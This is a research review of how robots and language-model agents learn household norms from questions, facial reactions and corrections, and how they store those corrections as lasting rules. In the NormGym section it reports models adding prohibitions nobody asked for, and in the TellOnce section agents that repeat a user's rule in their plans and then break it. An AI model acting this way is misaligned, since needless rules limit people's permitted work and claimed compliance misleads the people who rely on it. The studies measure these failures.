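*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) reports that participants found a robot more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions. But Cakmak and Thomaz note that people dislike a constant stream of questions and sometimes ignore questions they consider bad.

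### When asking weakens the norm

A question can also give people the wrong idea about what the robot is willing to do. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people a video of a person talking to a robot in a laboratory. Half heard the person say, "Please knock over the computer," and the robot ask whether to knock over the left one or the right one. The other half heard the same exchange about inspecting a computer.

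Before and after the video, participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible the robot would think it was. At first, most considered it clearly wrong. Both ratings rose about one standard deviation more among those who had heard the robot ask which computer to knock over, a large effect. The robot's question seems to have made the act more acceptable to the people watching.

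A likely explanation is that people ask only for information they need, so someone who asks "Which one?" seems to have agreed to act on one of the objects. Robots mistakenly gave this impression because their software asked for clarification as soon as it found an ambiguous phrase, before it checked whether the action was allowed. Even if the robot later refused to knock over the computer on the left, it would not have ruled out knocking over the one on the right.

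Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request, not the robot's reply, could have caused the change, since only one group heard anyone ask for a computer to be knocked over. Their follow-up, *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, deals with this objection and offers a remedy. Before asking anything, a robot running DIARC now simulates each possible meaning of the request and checks it against its list of forbidden actions and results:

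- If no meaning is permissible and feasible, the robot says why it can't do any of them.
- If exactly one is, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and does it.
- If several are, it asks the person to choose among those only.

For example, a robot that must not touch a fragile vase hears "Get the vase" when there is also a plastic one. It says it will get the plastic vase and explains why it can't get the fragile one. This way it doesn't have to ask a question, but it could guess wrong if the person meant a third vase that it can't see.

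The researchers tested the remedy with 80 people, who watched a man ask a robot to steal the cash box. In one version the robot asked whether he meant the green box or the red one, and in the other it said that it couldn't steal either because stealing was forbidden. Those who saw it object rated the theft as less permissible, the robot as more intelligent, and its reply as more appropriate. Both groups heard the same request, so the robot's reply must have caused the difference. But the researchers took no ratings beforehand, so the results can't show whether the objection strengthened the norm or just avoided weakening it.

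This remedy works only if the robot already knows that the action is forbidden. When it doesn't know, it could at least ask about the norm before the details. If a guest tells it to throw out the old letters, it should ask "Is it all right to throw away Casey's letters?" before it asks "The ones on the desk or the ones in the hall?" The first question leaves open whether the robot will throw them away. Jackson and Williams suggest a similar question for the laboratory, "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" They had not yet tested whether asking this protects the norm as well as refusing does.

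## What can a robot learn from a frown or a look?

People often react to a robot without meaning to teach it anything. As the arm moves towards the blue mug, Casey looks up and frowns but says nothing. A robot that could learn from such implicit signals would need fewer spoken corrections, and nobody would have to make any extra effort. But to get from Casey's frown to a norm, the robot has to do five things:

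1. Detect the reaction. Casey's face may change only slightly, and for less than half a second.
2. Decide whether the robot caused it. Casey may be reading a gas bill.
3. Find the action responsible. Casey may object to the reach, or to the drawer that the robot left open ten seconds ago.
4. Work out what the reaction means. Casey may think the robot is breaking a norm, but may also be surprised to see it there, or worried that it will drop the mug.
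5. Generalise. The robot has to get from this mug to a norm about, say, other people's things.

The errors compound across the five steps. If the robot gets each step right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Even at 90% per step, it would draw the wrong lesson from about four frowns in ten.

### EMPATHIC

Before 2020, researchers who trained software from facial expressions usually asked people to make expressions deliberately to teach it. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recorded spontaneous reactions instead. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid the viewers in proportion to the taxi's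 earnings so that they would care what happened, and told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

Before training a model, the six researchers tried to read the faces themselves. They watched each viewer next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. On a scale where 1 is the correct order, −1 is the reverse and guessing averages 0, they scored 0.21 on average. The best of them scored 0.57 and the worst −0.18. So the faces contained information about the rewards, but even people studying the problem varied a lot in how much of it they could use.

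The system they then built works like this:

1. Software measures the movements of the viewer's facial muscles and head in each video frame, and picks out nods and shakes by their rhythm.
2. A neural network takes a short stretch of these measurements around each event. The stretch includes some time afterwards, because people may react late. The network estimates the probability that the event was worth −5, −1 or +6.
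3. The system combines the estimates from a whole episode using Bayes' rule, and picks the most probable ranking of the objects.

On new recordings of the same viewers, these rankings were significantly better than chance. Ten new people then watched a taxi that used their faces to update its estimate of the rewards as it drove. In nine of the ten sessions, it did better than a taxi moving at random. In seven, it ended up favouring rewards that would lead to the best driving.

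The network's input is only faces, with nothing from the game, so the researchers could also try it on a different task. Fourteen of the original viewers watched a robot arm that earned points for putting cans in a recycling bin and lost them for putting in anything else. For this task, the researchers dropped the estimates of −5, −1 and +6 and kept only how positive each reaction looked. They suspected that people react to a whole pick-and-place movement rather than to each small motion of the arm, so they averaged this measure over each attempt and then over all the viewers. The resulting ranking of eight attempts matched the true scores fairly well (0.70 on the same scale).

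The signal that transferred to the robot was a rough measure of whether people were pleased. Cui and colleagues got it by pooling the facial reactions of about a dozen people per attempt, and few households have that many people watching a robot. These viewers also had nothing else to look at and were reacting to money rather than manners. The experiment shows that a model can infer from facial reactions whether an attempt went well or badly, but this is still far from learning a norm.

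### How well can a model read a new face?

Differences between people's faces are a serious obstacle to detecting failures from viewers' reactions. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of robots and humans failing, along with videos in which nothing went wrong. They filmed the viewers with an ordinary camera and with small cameras worn around the neck, then used models to classify whether each viewer was watching a failure. For people not included in the training data, the models were right 60.6% of the time using facial features from the ordinary video and 65.8% of the time using the neck cameras. Always answering "no failure" would have been right about 58% of the time.

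Training a model on just 5% of the recordings of the person it was judging raised these figures to 78.8% and 84.7%. That is a big improvement, and a household robot would have plenty of time to record Casey's face. But the researchers picked the 5% at random from the whole session, so many test moments came within a second or so of a training moment, when the person probably looked much the same. The model might do worse on recordings from another day.

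Other results on new people are no better. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect failures from webcam videos. The paper's baseline model scored barely above chance at detecting whether someone had watched a failure (an F1 score of 0.502). It did slightly better at the more useful task of detecting, from about two seconds of video, whether a viewer expected an action to end badly. A robot that could do this reliably might stop before it broke a norm. Three teams submitted working models, and each beat the baseline in at least one part of the competition.

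These experiments used videos of mishaps, which people tend to find funny or alarming. People may react much less visibly to bad manners. For *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded 240 conversations in which a robot explained recipes. The robot sometimes interrupted, said too much or too little, or made an irrelevant remark. After each exchange, participants pressed a button to say whether it had made a mistake.

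The best model could not detect these mistakes from people's faces. Given one exchange with a mistake and one without, it scored the one with the mistake higher about 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. The same method worked reasonably well (78%) on short clips of people who looked obviously confused, so the method wasn't the main problem. Seventeen people who watched 20 of the exchanges without sound did no better than the model. They classified 56% correctly, while calling every clip "no mistake" would have scored 70%.

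Janssens and colleagues conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without showing it. The button may have made this worse, since someone who is about to report a mistake has less reason to frown at it. They also mention an earlier study in which a model could detect a robot's technical failures from people's head and shoulder movements, but it was less effective when the robot broke a social norm, so these movements may be less useful for teaching robots norms.

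Researchers know even less about differences between cultures. The people in the neck-camera study came from 11 countries, but the study did not compare them. *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) lists culture among the open questions. It also cites a study of a grocery-unpacking robot in which no two people reacted to the same error in the same way. Cui and colleagues warn that a model may work less well for groups poorly represented in its training data, and suggest training it on particular users to reduce the problem.

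A household robot could collect training data for reading expressions as it works. Every time Casey says "Don't!", the robot could save the previous few seconds of video as an example of how Casey looks when something is wrong. It would learn nothing this way about objections Casey never voices, which are the ones it most needs to detect.

### What was the frown about?

In a laboratory, participants have little to react to except the robot. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for three weeks and filmed 49 people using it. The robot made 43 errors, such as forgetting the cup, and people visibly reacted to 42 of them. But they also reacted to their friends, their phones, passers-by and things the robot did correctly. The table compares people's reactions to errors with their reactions during the rest of their visits.

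| Reaction | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 visits, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because a visit lasts much longer than an error. Still, a grimace was a very good sign that something had gone wrong, though a robot that relied on grimaces alone would have missed about four errors in five. Smiles were almost no help in detecting errors. People who had seen the robot fail earlier also reacted when it succeeded, with remarks such as "oh it worked this time", so a robot that took every strong reaction for disapproval would start avoiding the things it had just got right.

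Reactions could also come late. The average delay was 18.8 seconds, but delays varied so much that a few very slow reactions probably account for much of that average. People also reacted to the consequences of an error. In one case the robot dropped a coffee capsule, made the loading movements without it and then brewed plain water. If the robot had attributed people's reactions to its current action, it might have concluded that they objected to brewing.

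A robot is safer considering several possible causes of a frown at once, weighing each by how objectionable it is and how well the timing fits. For example, if Casey frowns 8 seconds after the robot picks up one of Blake's letters, 2 seconds after it opens a drawer, and just after a message arrives on Casey's phone, the robot would weigh all three events as possible causes.

| Possible cause | Chance that it annoyed Casey | Chance that the frown would come now if it did | Product | Share of total |
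|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the letter | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 40% |
| Opening the drawer | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 20% |
| The message | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 40% |

The robot's latest action involved the drawer, but that is the least likely cause of the person's reaction. To work this out, the robot needs some idea of which actions annoy people, and a language model's knowledge of ordinary manners could supply it.

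Knowing where Casey is looking would help too. If Casey is five times as likely to be looking at the robot when it caused the frown, then seeing Casey look at it changes the three shares to 59%, 29% and 12%. In *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures Using Gaze Dynamics in Collaborative Tasks*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2025) tracked the eyes of 26 people solving puzzles with a robot. They used where people looked and how often they shifted their gaze to train models to detect whether the robot had failed, and whether the failure was in its decision or its execution.

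Gaze isn't a reliable signal for everyone, though. *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras* (2026) describes a system that turned the page of a set of instructions when the user's gaze showed they were ready. It worked less than half the time for 4 of the 17 people tested. Glasses and reflected sunlight interfered with the tracker, and three people rarely looked at the robot's face.

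Stiber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to a reaction that several people share. In their groups, however, one person's reaction often set off the others'. If Blake laughs because Casey laughed, the two laughs are only one piece of evidence. But people in groups also talked to each other about what had gone wrong, and volunteered details about 96% of the robot's errors, compared with 15% for people on their own. A robot might therefore learn more by listening to Casey talk to Blake than by watching either of their faces.

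### Asking instead of guessing

A robot can avoid much of this guesswork by treating a reaction as a reason to ask. The robot arm in Stiber, Taylor and Huang's *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) watches the user's face and listens for remarks such as "you missed it". If it detects a possible reaction while it is moving or within three seconds after it stops, it pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the user says nothing is wrong, the robot becomes less sensitive to faces for a while.

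Fourteen people used this robot for an assembly task and a packing task. It detected every error they noticed, although they reported many of these themselves. Faces and stray remarks accounted for 38.5% of detections in the assembly task and 53.8% in the packing task. The robot detected assembly errors after 9.0 seconds on average, compared with 11.2 seconds for a version that waited for people to report them.

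People didn't mind the false alarms and even saw them as a sign that the robot was paying attention. One participant felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had done something wrong and was relieved when it noticed. This is encouraging for norms, which people may be too polite to enforce. But each person used the robot for less than an hour, and a household might be less patient after a month of unnecessary questions.

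The three-second check only establishes that the robot was doing something at the time. Neither the check nor the question identifies which movement caused the reaction. That is enough for spotting an error in a packing task, where the robot has a preprogrammed way to correct it, but not for learning a norm.

### A broken norm or a broken glass?

If a glass slips out of the gripper, Casey will probably wince, but the robot needs to improve its grip rather than learn a new norm. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) review research that separates performance errors, such as dropping the glass, from social errors, such as interrupting someone. The strength of a person's reaction is a poor way to tell the two apart. The review cites a study in which more severe failures drew faster and more expressive reactions, so a smashed glass may well get a bigger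 reaction than a borrowed mug.

The robot's own records are more useful. If the robot dropped the glass, the accident is enough to explain the wince. If everything went as planned and Casey still frowned, Casey may object to the plan.

Even then, the reaction may not involve a norm. The coffee robot deliberately took two cups at a time so that the full ones wouldn't be too hot to hold, but some people mistook this for an error. A robot in this position should explain the second cup rather than learn a norm against it.

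Most available training data doesn't make these distinctions. The webcam videos in the 2026 competition are labeled only as failure or no failure, or by whether the viewer expected things to go well. According to Parreira and colleagues, the first edition, in 2024, had separate labels for robot mistakes, user awkwardness and breakdowns in the interaction. Awkwardness is probably the closest of the three to a reaction to bad manners, but people can feel awkward with a robot that has done nothing wrong.

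### NormGym: what if the signals were perfectly clear?

A robot that could read every reaction correctly would still have to work out the norm. NormGym tests this step almost in isolation. Because the red X appears immediately, the newcomer can see who broke the hidden norm and with which move, without doubting what the X refers to.

Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms of four kinds:

- Access: for example, nobody may leave by the left door.
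- Procedure: agents may move only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination: the queue must go one step to the left and then straight away from the counter.
- Allocation: at most two agents may be in a marked area at once.

The newcomer shares a café with other simulated agents, who run errands such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. On each of the 200 steps, it moves one square or waits, and records what it thinks the norm is. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the norm and keeps breaking it, which gives the newcomer violations to learn from. The newcomer then uses its final belief in new test episodes, where the most direct route always breaks the norm. It succeeds only if it completes both parts of its errand without breaking the norm. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes.

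| Model | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, unfamiliar layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

The models lost most of their points because they had worked out the wrong norm, or only part of the right one. The errands themselves were not the difficulty, since Opus 5 completed 95.7% of them if violations are ignored. The last row shows that following a known norm was not hard either.

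Li and colleagues report a success rate of 88% for people, which counts only the best performance on each norm rather than the average. They tested 50 people on two norms each, out of a set of 25, or about four attempts per norm. If every attempt had an independent 41% chance of success, the best of four would succeed 1 − 0.59⁴ of the time, which is also 88%. The figure shows what the researchers intended it to show, that people can solve most of these problems, but it doesn't show that a typical person does better than Opus 5.

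### Learning from other people's mistakes

The models learned most from breaking the norm themselves. They learned less from seeing someone else get a red X, and hardly anything from seeing others comply. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. Even three-year-olds can pick up a norm by watching one adult.

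In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, it saw other agents break this supposed norm 173 times without getting a red X, but it revised its belief only after getting a red X itself. NormGym marks every violation, so any one of those 173 moves was enough to refute the belief. An unpunished act would prove little in a household, where violations can go unmarked.

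The way the researchers presented the evidence may have contributed to this. At each step, the model's instructions stated in words when it had been sanctioned, and its memory recorded these occasions. Other agents' sanctions appeared only as marks in the picture. A model that reads text better than it spots a small red X would learn more from its own violations for that reason alone. But this can't fully explain the 173 moves, since the model also received the other agents' positions as text.

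The models weren't just copying the other agents, either. The researchers took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. On one of the other two, it took the pauses for a rule about queueing and giving way, when the actual norm was about a door.

The models also inferred rules that had no basis in the real norm. These made up 43% of the separate rules in Opus 5's final beliefs. In one run, Opus 5 correctly inferred how the queue should bend but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Extra prohibitions like these are hard to unlearn because an agent that obeys them never gets evidence that they are wrong.

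Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The untrained model never succeeded. The best version, trained both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves were permitted, succeeded in 7 of 51 episodes (13.7%), which is too small a sample to give a precise rate. Training only on choosing moves gave a 2.0% success rate, and training only on judging gave 0%. Even after training, the model barely changed its beliefs when it watched other agents. Larger models might gain more from the same training, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

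A real household would be harder than NormGym in most respects. NormGym has one unchanging norm at a time, in a grid world where the other agents follow scripts and every sanction is clear and immediate. In a household, the models would have to make the same inference from reactions like Casey's frown instead of a red X, and those reactions are often late, ambiguous or missing.

Because inferring a norm is different from being told it, a robot that sees Casey frown should probably ask a question that invites Casey to state the norm, such as "Should I leave your things alone?" Asking "Is everything going according to plan?" would confirm that something is wrong, but the robot would still have to infer the norm.

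## How do language-model robots turn a correction into a standing rule?

If Casey answers the robot's question with "Yes, leave my things alone," the robot has the norm in words but still has to remember it. A language model starts each session with only the text its software gives it, so it won't have last week's conversation unless the robot saved a record of it. A standing rule is a correction or instruction that the robot stores and applies in later sessions until someone changes it.

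Suppose the robot starts vacuuming outside the study, and Casey mutes a video call to say, "Not while I'm on a call! Unless there's glass on the floor." To make this a standing rule, the robot has to go through seven steps:

1. Notice that the remark is a correction. Casey is talking to the robot, not to the people on the call, and is objecting to the vacuuming.
2. Decide whether it should last. "While I'm on a call" describes a kind of occasion, so Casey probably means future calls too. "Not now!" would have been less clear.
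3. Write it as a rule with a scope and exceptions: no vacuuming near Casey during a call, except to clear up broken glass. Casey didn't mention distance, so the robot has to infer that vacuuming upstairs is fine.
4. File it under the right person. The rule protects Casey's calls, and Blake may not mind the noise.
5. Retrieve it at the right moment. On Thursday, Blake asks for a clean hall while Casey is on a call.
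6. Check the plan against it. The plan includes vacuuming the hall, so the robot does the upstairs rooms first.
7. Revise or delete it. In March, Casey buys a better headset and says, "You can vacuum during calls now."

Casey sees only that the robot is vacuuming during the next call, so a failure at any of the first six steps can look the same. Casey can't tell whether the robot never stored the rule, stored it in the wrong place, or read it and vacuumed anyway.

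### DROC and ARCHITECT

Early language-model robots could usually respond to a correction but didn't keep it for later tasks. *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, a system that used GPT-4 to control a real robot arm and kept corrections for later tasks.

When someone interrupts the robot to correct it, DROC uses a language model to decide whether the correction concerns the plan or a movement. Suppose the robot has to put scissors in a closed drawer and reaches for the scissors first. "You should open the drawer first" concerns the plan, while "Move a little bit to the right" concerns how the robot grips the handle. DROC then extracts what might be useful later. The first remark yields the constraint that the robot can hold only one thing at a time, and the second a better grip.

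For a new task, the language model picks past tasks that sound relevant, and an image model compares the objects involved. The images matter because two drawers in the same cabinet may need different grips if one has a knob and the other a horizontal handle.

Zha and colleagues compared DROC with Code as Policies, which has a language model write the robot's control program and treats every correction as a new instruction. DROC needed less than half as many corrections in the first round of a task, and few or none after two rounds. Three of the researchers gave the corrections.

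Other tests involved rules that were more like norms. In one, the robot set a dinner table and learned that the fork goes on the left and a hot dish goes on a heat mat. It then had to prepare for lunch. The results table shows the average number of corrections on such follow-up tasks. The comparison system saved its old plans without extracting any lessons from them.

| Kind of lesson | DROC | Saved plans only |
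|---|---|---|
| User's preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the robot can do | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
| Facts about the scene | 0.5 | 1.5 |

These averages are rough because they come from only seven pairs of tasks, with three trials of each. DROC also skips some of the seven steps. It identifies which parts of a correction might generalise, but doesn't determine whether the speaker meant them to last. It also stores lessons by task rather than by person.

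In ARCHITECT, the system described in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 writes a program for each task. When the program fails and a person explains what went wrong, the model condenses the explanation into a short rule or piece of code and adds it to a skill library. The model reads the whole library before it writes another program, which simplifies retrieval.

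Six people taught this robot to stand a cup upright on a table and then to stand a box upright on a shelf. The robot asked for help an average of 4.67 times per trial with an empty library, and 0.83 times with the library from that person's earlier session. When nobody could help with the box, the robot failed for all six people without the library and succeeded for four of them with the library.

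The quality of the corrections mattered too. Averaged over eight other tasks, ARCHITECT succeeded in 81% of attempts after corrections from a person, but only 38% after corrections from a vision-language model. When the robot's depth camera was wrong, for instance, people could see that the gripper was letting go too far above a surface.

Most of these lessons were about movement, such as "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left". People usually notice a bad lesson of this kind because the robot drops the cup, but they may never notice a badly learned norm. Chen and colleagues report that if a grasp happened to succeed, nobody corrected it, so the library contained nothing to help when a similar grasp failed later. The same problem applies to norms, so a robot that has only ever vacuumed while Casey was out will have no rule about calls.

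### This time or from now on?

Some facts about a robot are permanent, such as having one arm, but many household remarks apply only for a while. *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot assistant with an explicit filter for such remarks. Its planning model can store a preference as soon as someone states it. After each plan finishes, another model call reviews the conversation and stores anything the planner missed.

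Both follow the same instruction: "Only write facts that will still be true in future sessions." They should therefore ignore "I don't want meat today" and "no salt this time". A prohibition goes in the "avoid" section of the person's file only if it is meant to last. In one example, Bob mentions that he always takes a charger with him, even to the gym, and that he needs to leave by five today. CarryOn stores the charger habit but not the deadline.

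*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for agents that write software. If a user has asked for concise answers, "be detailed this time" suspends the rule for one task, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" immediately becomes a rule for that project, so the user doesn't have to repeat it.

TellOnce first reads the user's message without its context and treats doubtful cases as possible corrections. A false alarm does little harm at this point, because a later step can still filter it out. If the meaning is unclear, TellOnce searches the same session for up to five relevant excerpts. If it is still unclear what the user wants or where the rule applies, TellOnce doesn't create a rule.

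The examples are easier than much of what people say at home, because "today" and "from now on" specify how long the instruction applies. "No salt!" could apply only to tonight's soup, or to every meal because of Casey's blood pressure. When the duration is unclear, it is usually sensible to store nothing, because the household will complain about one salty soup sooner than it works out why every soup is bland. The exceptions are mistakes that could cause serious harm if repeated. If a guest says "No nuts!", the robot should keep the rule for the time being and ask how long it applies.

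### Whose words, and whose file?

TellOnce ties every stored rule to exact quotations from the user. One model call interprets the correction, and a second compares that interpretation with the user's words and the existing rules before changing anything. The surrounding conversation can show what "that" refers to but can't add requirements. If a proposed rule goes beyond what the user said, TellOnce sends it back once for revision and discards it if the revised rule still does.

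Storing the person's exact words with the rule should reduce the overgeneralization that Liang and colleagues found in agents' notes. The robot can still misinterpret those words, but if it stores "no vacuuming while Casey is working" next to "Not while I'm on a call", Casey or a later check can catch that the rule is too broad.

CarryOn keeps a separate text file of each user's habits, preferences and prohibitions. The file also lists the user's belongings, sometimes with a photograph, so that the robot can find the right object when someone says "go pick up mine".

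Wang and colleagues tested the files on a real robot arm. A user described a diet in one conversation, the researchers restarted the program, and in the next conversation the user asked only, "Make me a sandwich." All 24 steps the robot chose were correct. In another test, two people with different habits both had files, and one asked the robot to pack for an outing. The robot got 16 of 18 steps right. Both results count individual steps, and a sandwich took three or four in the published examples, so 24 steps would make only six to eight sandwiches. The results also don't directly show how often CarryOn stored a remark when it shouldn't have.

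The robot can see everyone's file when it plans, but its instructions let it use only facts from the requester's file. This rightly keeps Blake from getting a vegetarian sandwich just because Casey is a vegetarian, but it is wrong for many norms. If Casey's file contains "no vacuuming during my calls" and Blake asks for a clean hall, then under these instructions the robot should ignore Casey's file and vacuum, even during a call. It would also ignore Casey's "don't touch my mug" if Blake asked for a mug.

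A norm therefore needs at least two labels, one for the person who taught it and one for the people whose requests it restricts. "Shoes stay off the table" restricts everyone's requests, so it belongs in a file for the whole household, which CarryOn doesn't have. (Whether Casey alone may add a rule to such a file is a separate question.)

CarryOn also relies on people to say who they are. It treats whoever introduced themselves last as the speaker. If Casey introduces themselves and leaves, and Blake then walks in and says "I've stopped eating meat" without giving a name, the robot may record Casey as a vegetarian.

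### Reading a rule and obeying it

The remaining steps are for the language model to read the rule and follow it. Zhou and colleagues tested this with corrections from about two months of one person's real work with coding agents. They wrote 19 new tasks containing 29 opportunities to repeat a mistake the user had already corrected. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

| What the model had | Preferences followed |
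|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules, each with a scope and a check | 70.1% |

Models given the right rule still broke it almost half the time. Some repeated the rule in their plans but didn't follow it, and others put finishing the task ahead of it. Picking out the relevant rules didn't help, which suggests that ARCHITECT loses little by reading its whole library, at least while the library is small. A household that taught its robot a new rule every two weeks would have about 26 rules after a year.

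When TellOnce learns a rule, it also prepares a check of whether the agent has followed it, and these checks accounted for its better results. A few rules, such as a word limit, need only a simple program to check them. Most need a language model, which gets a description of when the rule applies, what counts as breaking it and what evidence to look at.

Before using a check, TellOnce generates three to nine test cases, and another model call labels them without access to the expected answers. For Casey's rule, the cases might include vacuuming the hall during Casey's call (a violation), waiting until the call ends (compliance) and vacuuming when Casey is out (not applicable). If the label and the expected answer differ on whether the rule covers a call of Blake's, TellOnce rejects the check. It tries up to three versions of the check. If none works, it keeps a clear rule as guidance without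 a check and leaves an ambiguous rule inactive.

In a larger experiment, simulated users corrected the agents during training tasks. The researchers then froze the agents' memories and gave them new tasks without corrections. The table shows how often the agents broke at least one preference in a round of ClawArena, a set of office-style tasks. PGMem was the best of the rival memory systems.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
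|---|---|---|---|
| No memory between tasks | 99.8% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| PGMem | 73.6% | 81.5% | 88.1% |
| All of TellOnce's rules as text | 54.6% | 58.7% | 86.3% |
| Relevant rules as text | 49.8% | 55.5% | 84.7% |
| Full TellOnce, with checks | 34.7% | 39.2% | 68.8% |

Replacing PGMem's memories with TellOnce's rules cut violations by about 20 percentage points for the two GPT models, even without checks on the agent's work, but barely helped Haiku, the weakest of the three models. Checking the work and asking for revisions cut violations by a further 15 or 16 points for every model. A weaker model may therefore benefit more from checks than from better rules. However, the test used only three simulated users, and the results varied a lot between them, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

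On travel-planning tasks, TellOnce reduced violations to between 12.6% and 14.5%, and the checks contributed at most 2.7 points. Following preferences did not make the agents noticeably worse at the tasks in either experiment. The best agent still broke a preference in more than a third of the ClawArena rounds that came after its user had finished teaching it.

A coding agent has an advantage over a robot in that it can revise a reply before anyone reads it. TellOnce allows up to three revision requests per user message. It can also block an action before the agent takes it, but can only give feedback afterwards. Only blocking would help against noise during Casey's call.

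The robot may also lack the evidence it needs to apply a rule. If the study door is closed, it may not know whether Casey is on a call. TellOnce labels such cases "unknown", which doesn't count as following the rule but doesn't block the action either. A robot could treat "unknown" as a reason to vacuum somewhere else first.

### Changing a rule, and changing it back

CarryOn stores each fact under a heading, and a new fact under the same heading replaces the old one. When a vegetarian user started eating ham, the next plan included ham. The real robot got 20 of 24 steps right after users changed their preferences, compared with 24 of 24 before. Replacement is simple but can erase too much. If the robot filed "not during calls" and "start with the kitchen" under the same heading, "vacuuming", the second instruction would delete the first.

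TellOnce is more conservative. It compares a correction with its existing rules and can revise, split or replace them, but it removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back. "You can vacuum upstairs when I'm on a call" would add an exception to Casey's rule and leave the rest of it intact. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they tested revisions mainly on single components under controlled conditions, not with users who kept changing their minds.

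Some changes in routine are temporary but recur. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates homes in which a resident falls ill, recovers and later falls ill again. During the illness, a glass that is normally in the kitchen tends to be on the bedroom nightstand. The robot has to find such objects by searching up to three rooms, and nobody tells it that anyone is ill.

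The study compared memories made of written notes, which a language model revised every night, with memories that kept the robot's raw sightings of each object. One method used no language model and searched the rooms where the robot had seen the object, starting with the most recent. The first column shows how often the robot chose the right room first. The other columns show how many percentage points this figure fell on the first day of each illness, for objects that changed rooms.

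| Memory | Right room first | Fall, first illness | Fall, second illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sightings and notes | 85.6% | 57 | 29 |
| Raw sightings only | 85.2% | 47 | 25 |
| Most recent rooms, no language model | 82.1% | 59 | 31 |
| Notes, each with a condition | 77.0% | 51 | 48 |
| Notes rewritten and merged over time | 76.0% | 66 | 63 |

Robots that kept their sightings handled the second illness about twice as well. Robots with only notes did hardly any better than the first time, and adding notes to the sightings made no measurable difference. When the researchers deleted all sightings from the first illness, the simple method lost all of its advantage in the second.

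The notes recorded where things went but not why. A week after the resident recovered, the language models had 426 notes that placed objects where they had been during the illness. None of these notes mentioned illness, while 238 gave a time of day as the condition and 133 used "always".

Telling the model the cause helped only briefly. In eight runs, the researchers told it that a resident was ill, and it correctly predicted the room in 47 of 59 questions the next day. But in seven of those runs, it later dropped the illness from its notes. In one, it saw the resident in the office once and dropped the illness, but recorded the glass on the nightstand as an ordinary fact.

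The evidence on the second illness comes from only three simulated households, each with 4 to 11 relevant questions on the first day of that illness. The simple method led partly because its memory was updated after every room. When its memory was updated only at night, as the notes were, it was no better at choosing the first room than the notes with conditions.

The study is about objects, but a norm can lose its reason in the same way. Suppose Blake is ill and Casey says, "No vacuuming in the mornings while Blake's in bed." If a nightly update shortens this to "no vacuuming before noon", the robot will follow a pointless rule once Blake is better. If someone then cancels the rule, the robot will have to learn it again the next time Blake is ill. Keeping Casey's original words and the date would let the robot work out when the rule should apply again.

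Robots can't keep everything they see and hear. Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, gave the humanoid robot ARMAR-7 a memory that deletes old events unless a language model judges them relevant. The model applies written rules learned from complaints. If someone asks about an event the robot has forgotten, their feedback becomes a rule about what to remember in future, such as where it saw valuable items. Deleting events this way made the memory 45% smaller, and accuracy was 70% higher in the second round of questions than in the first.

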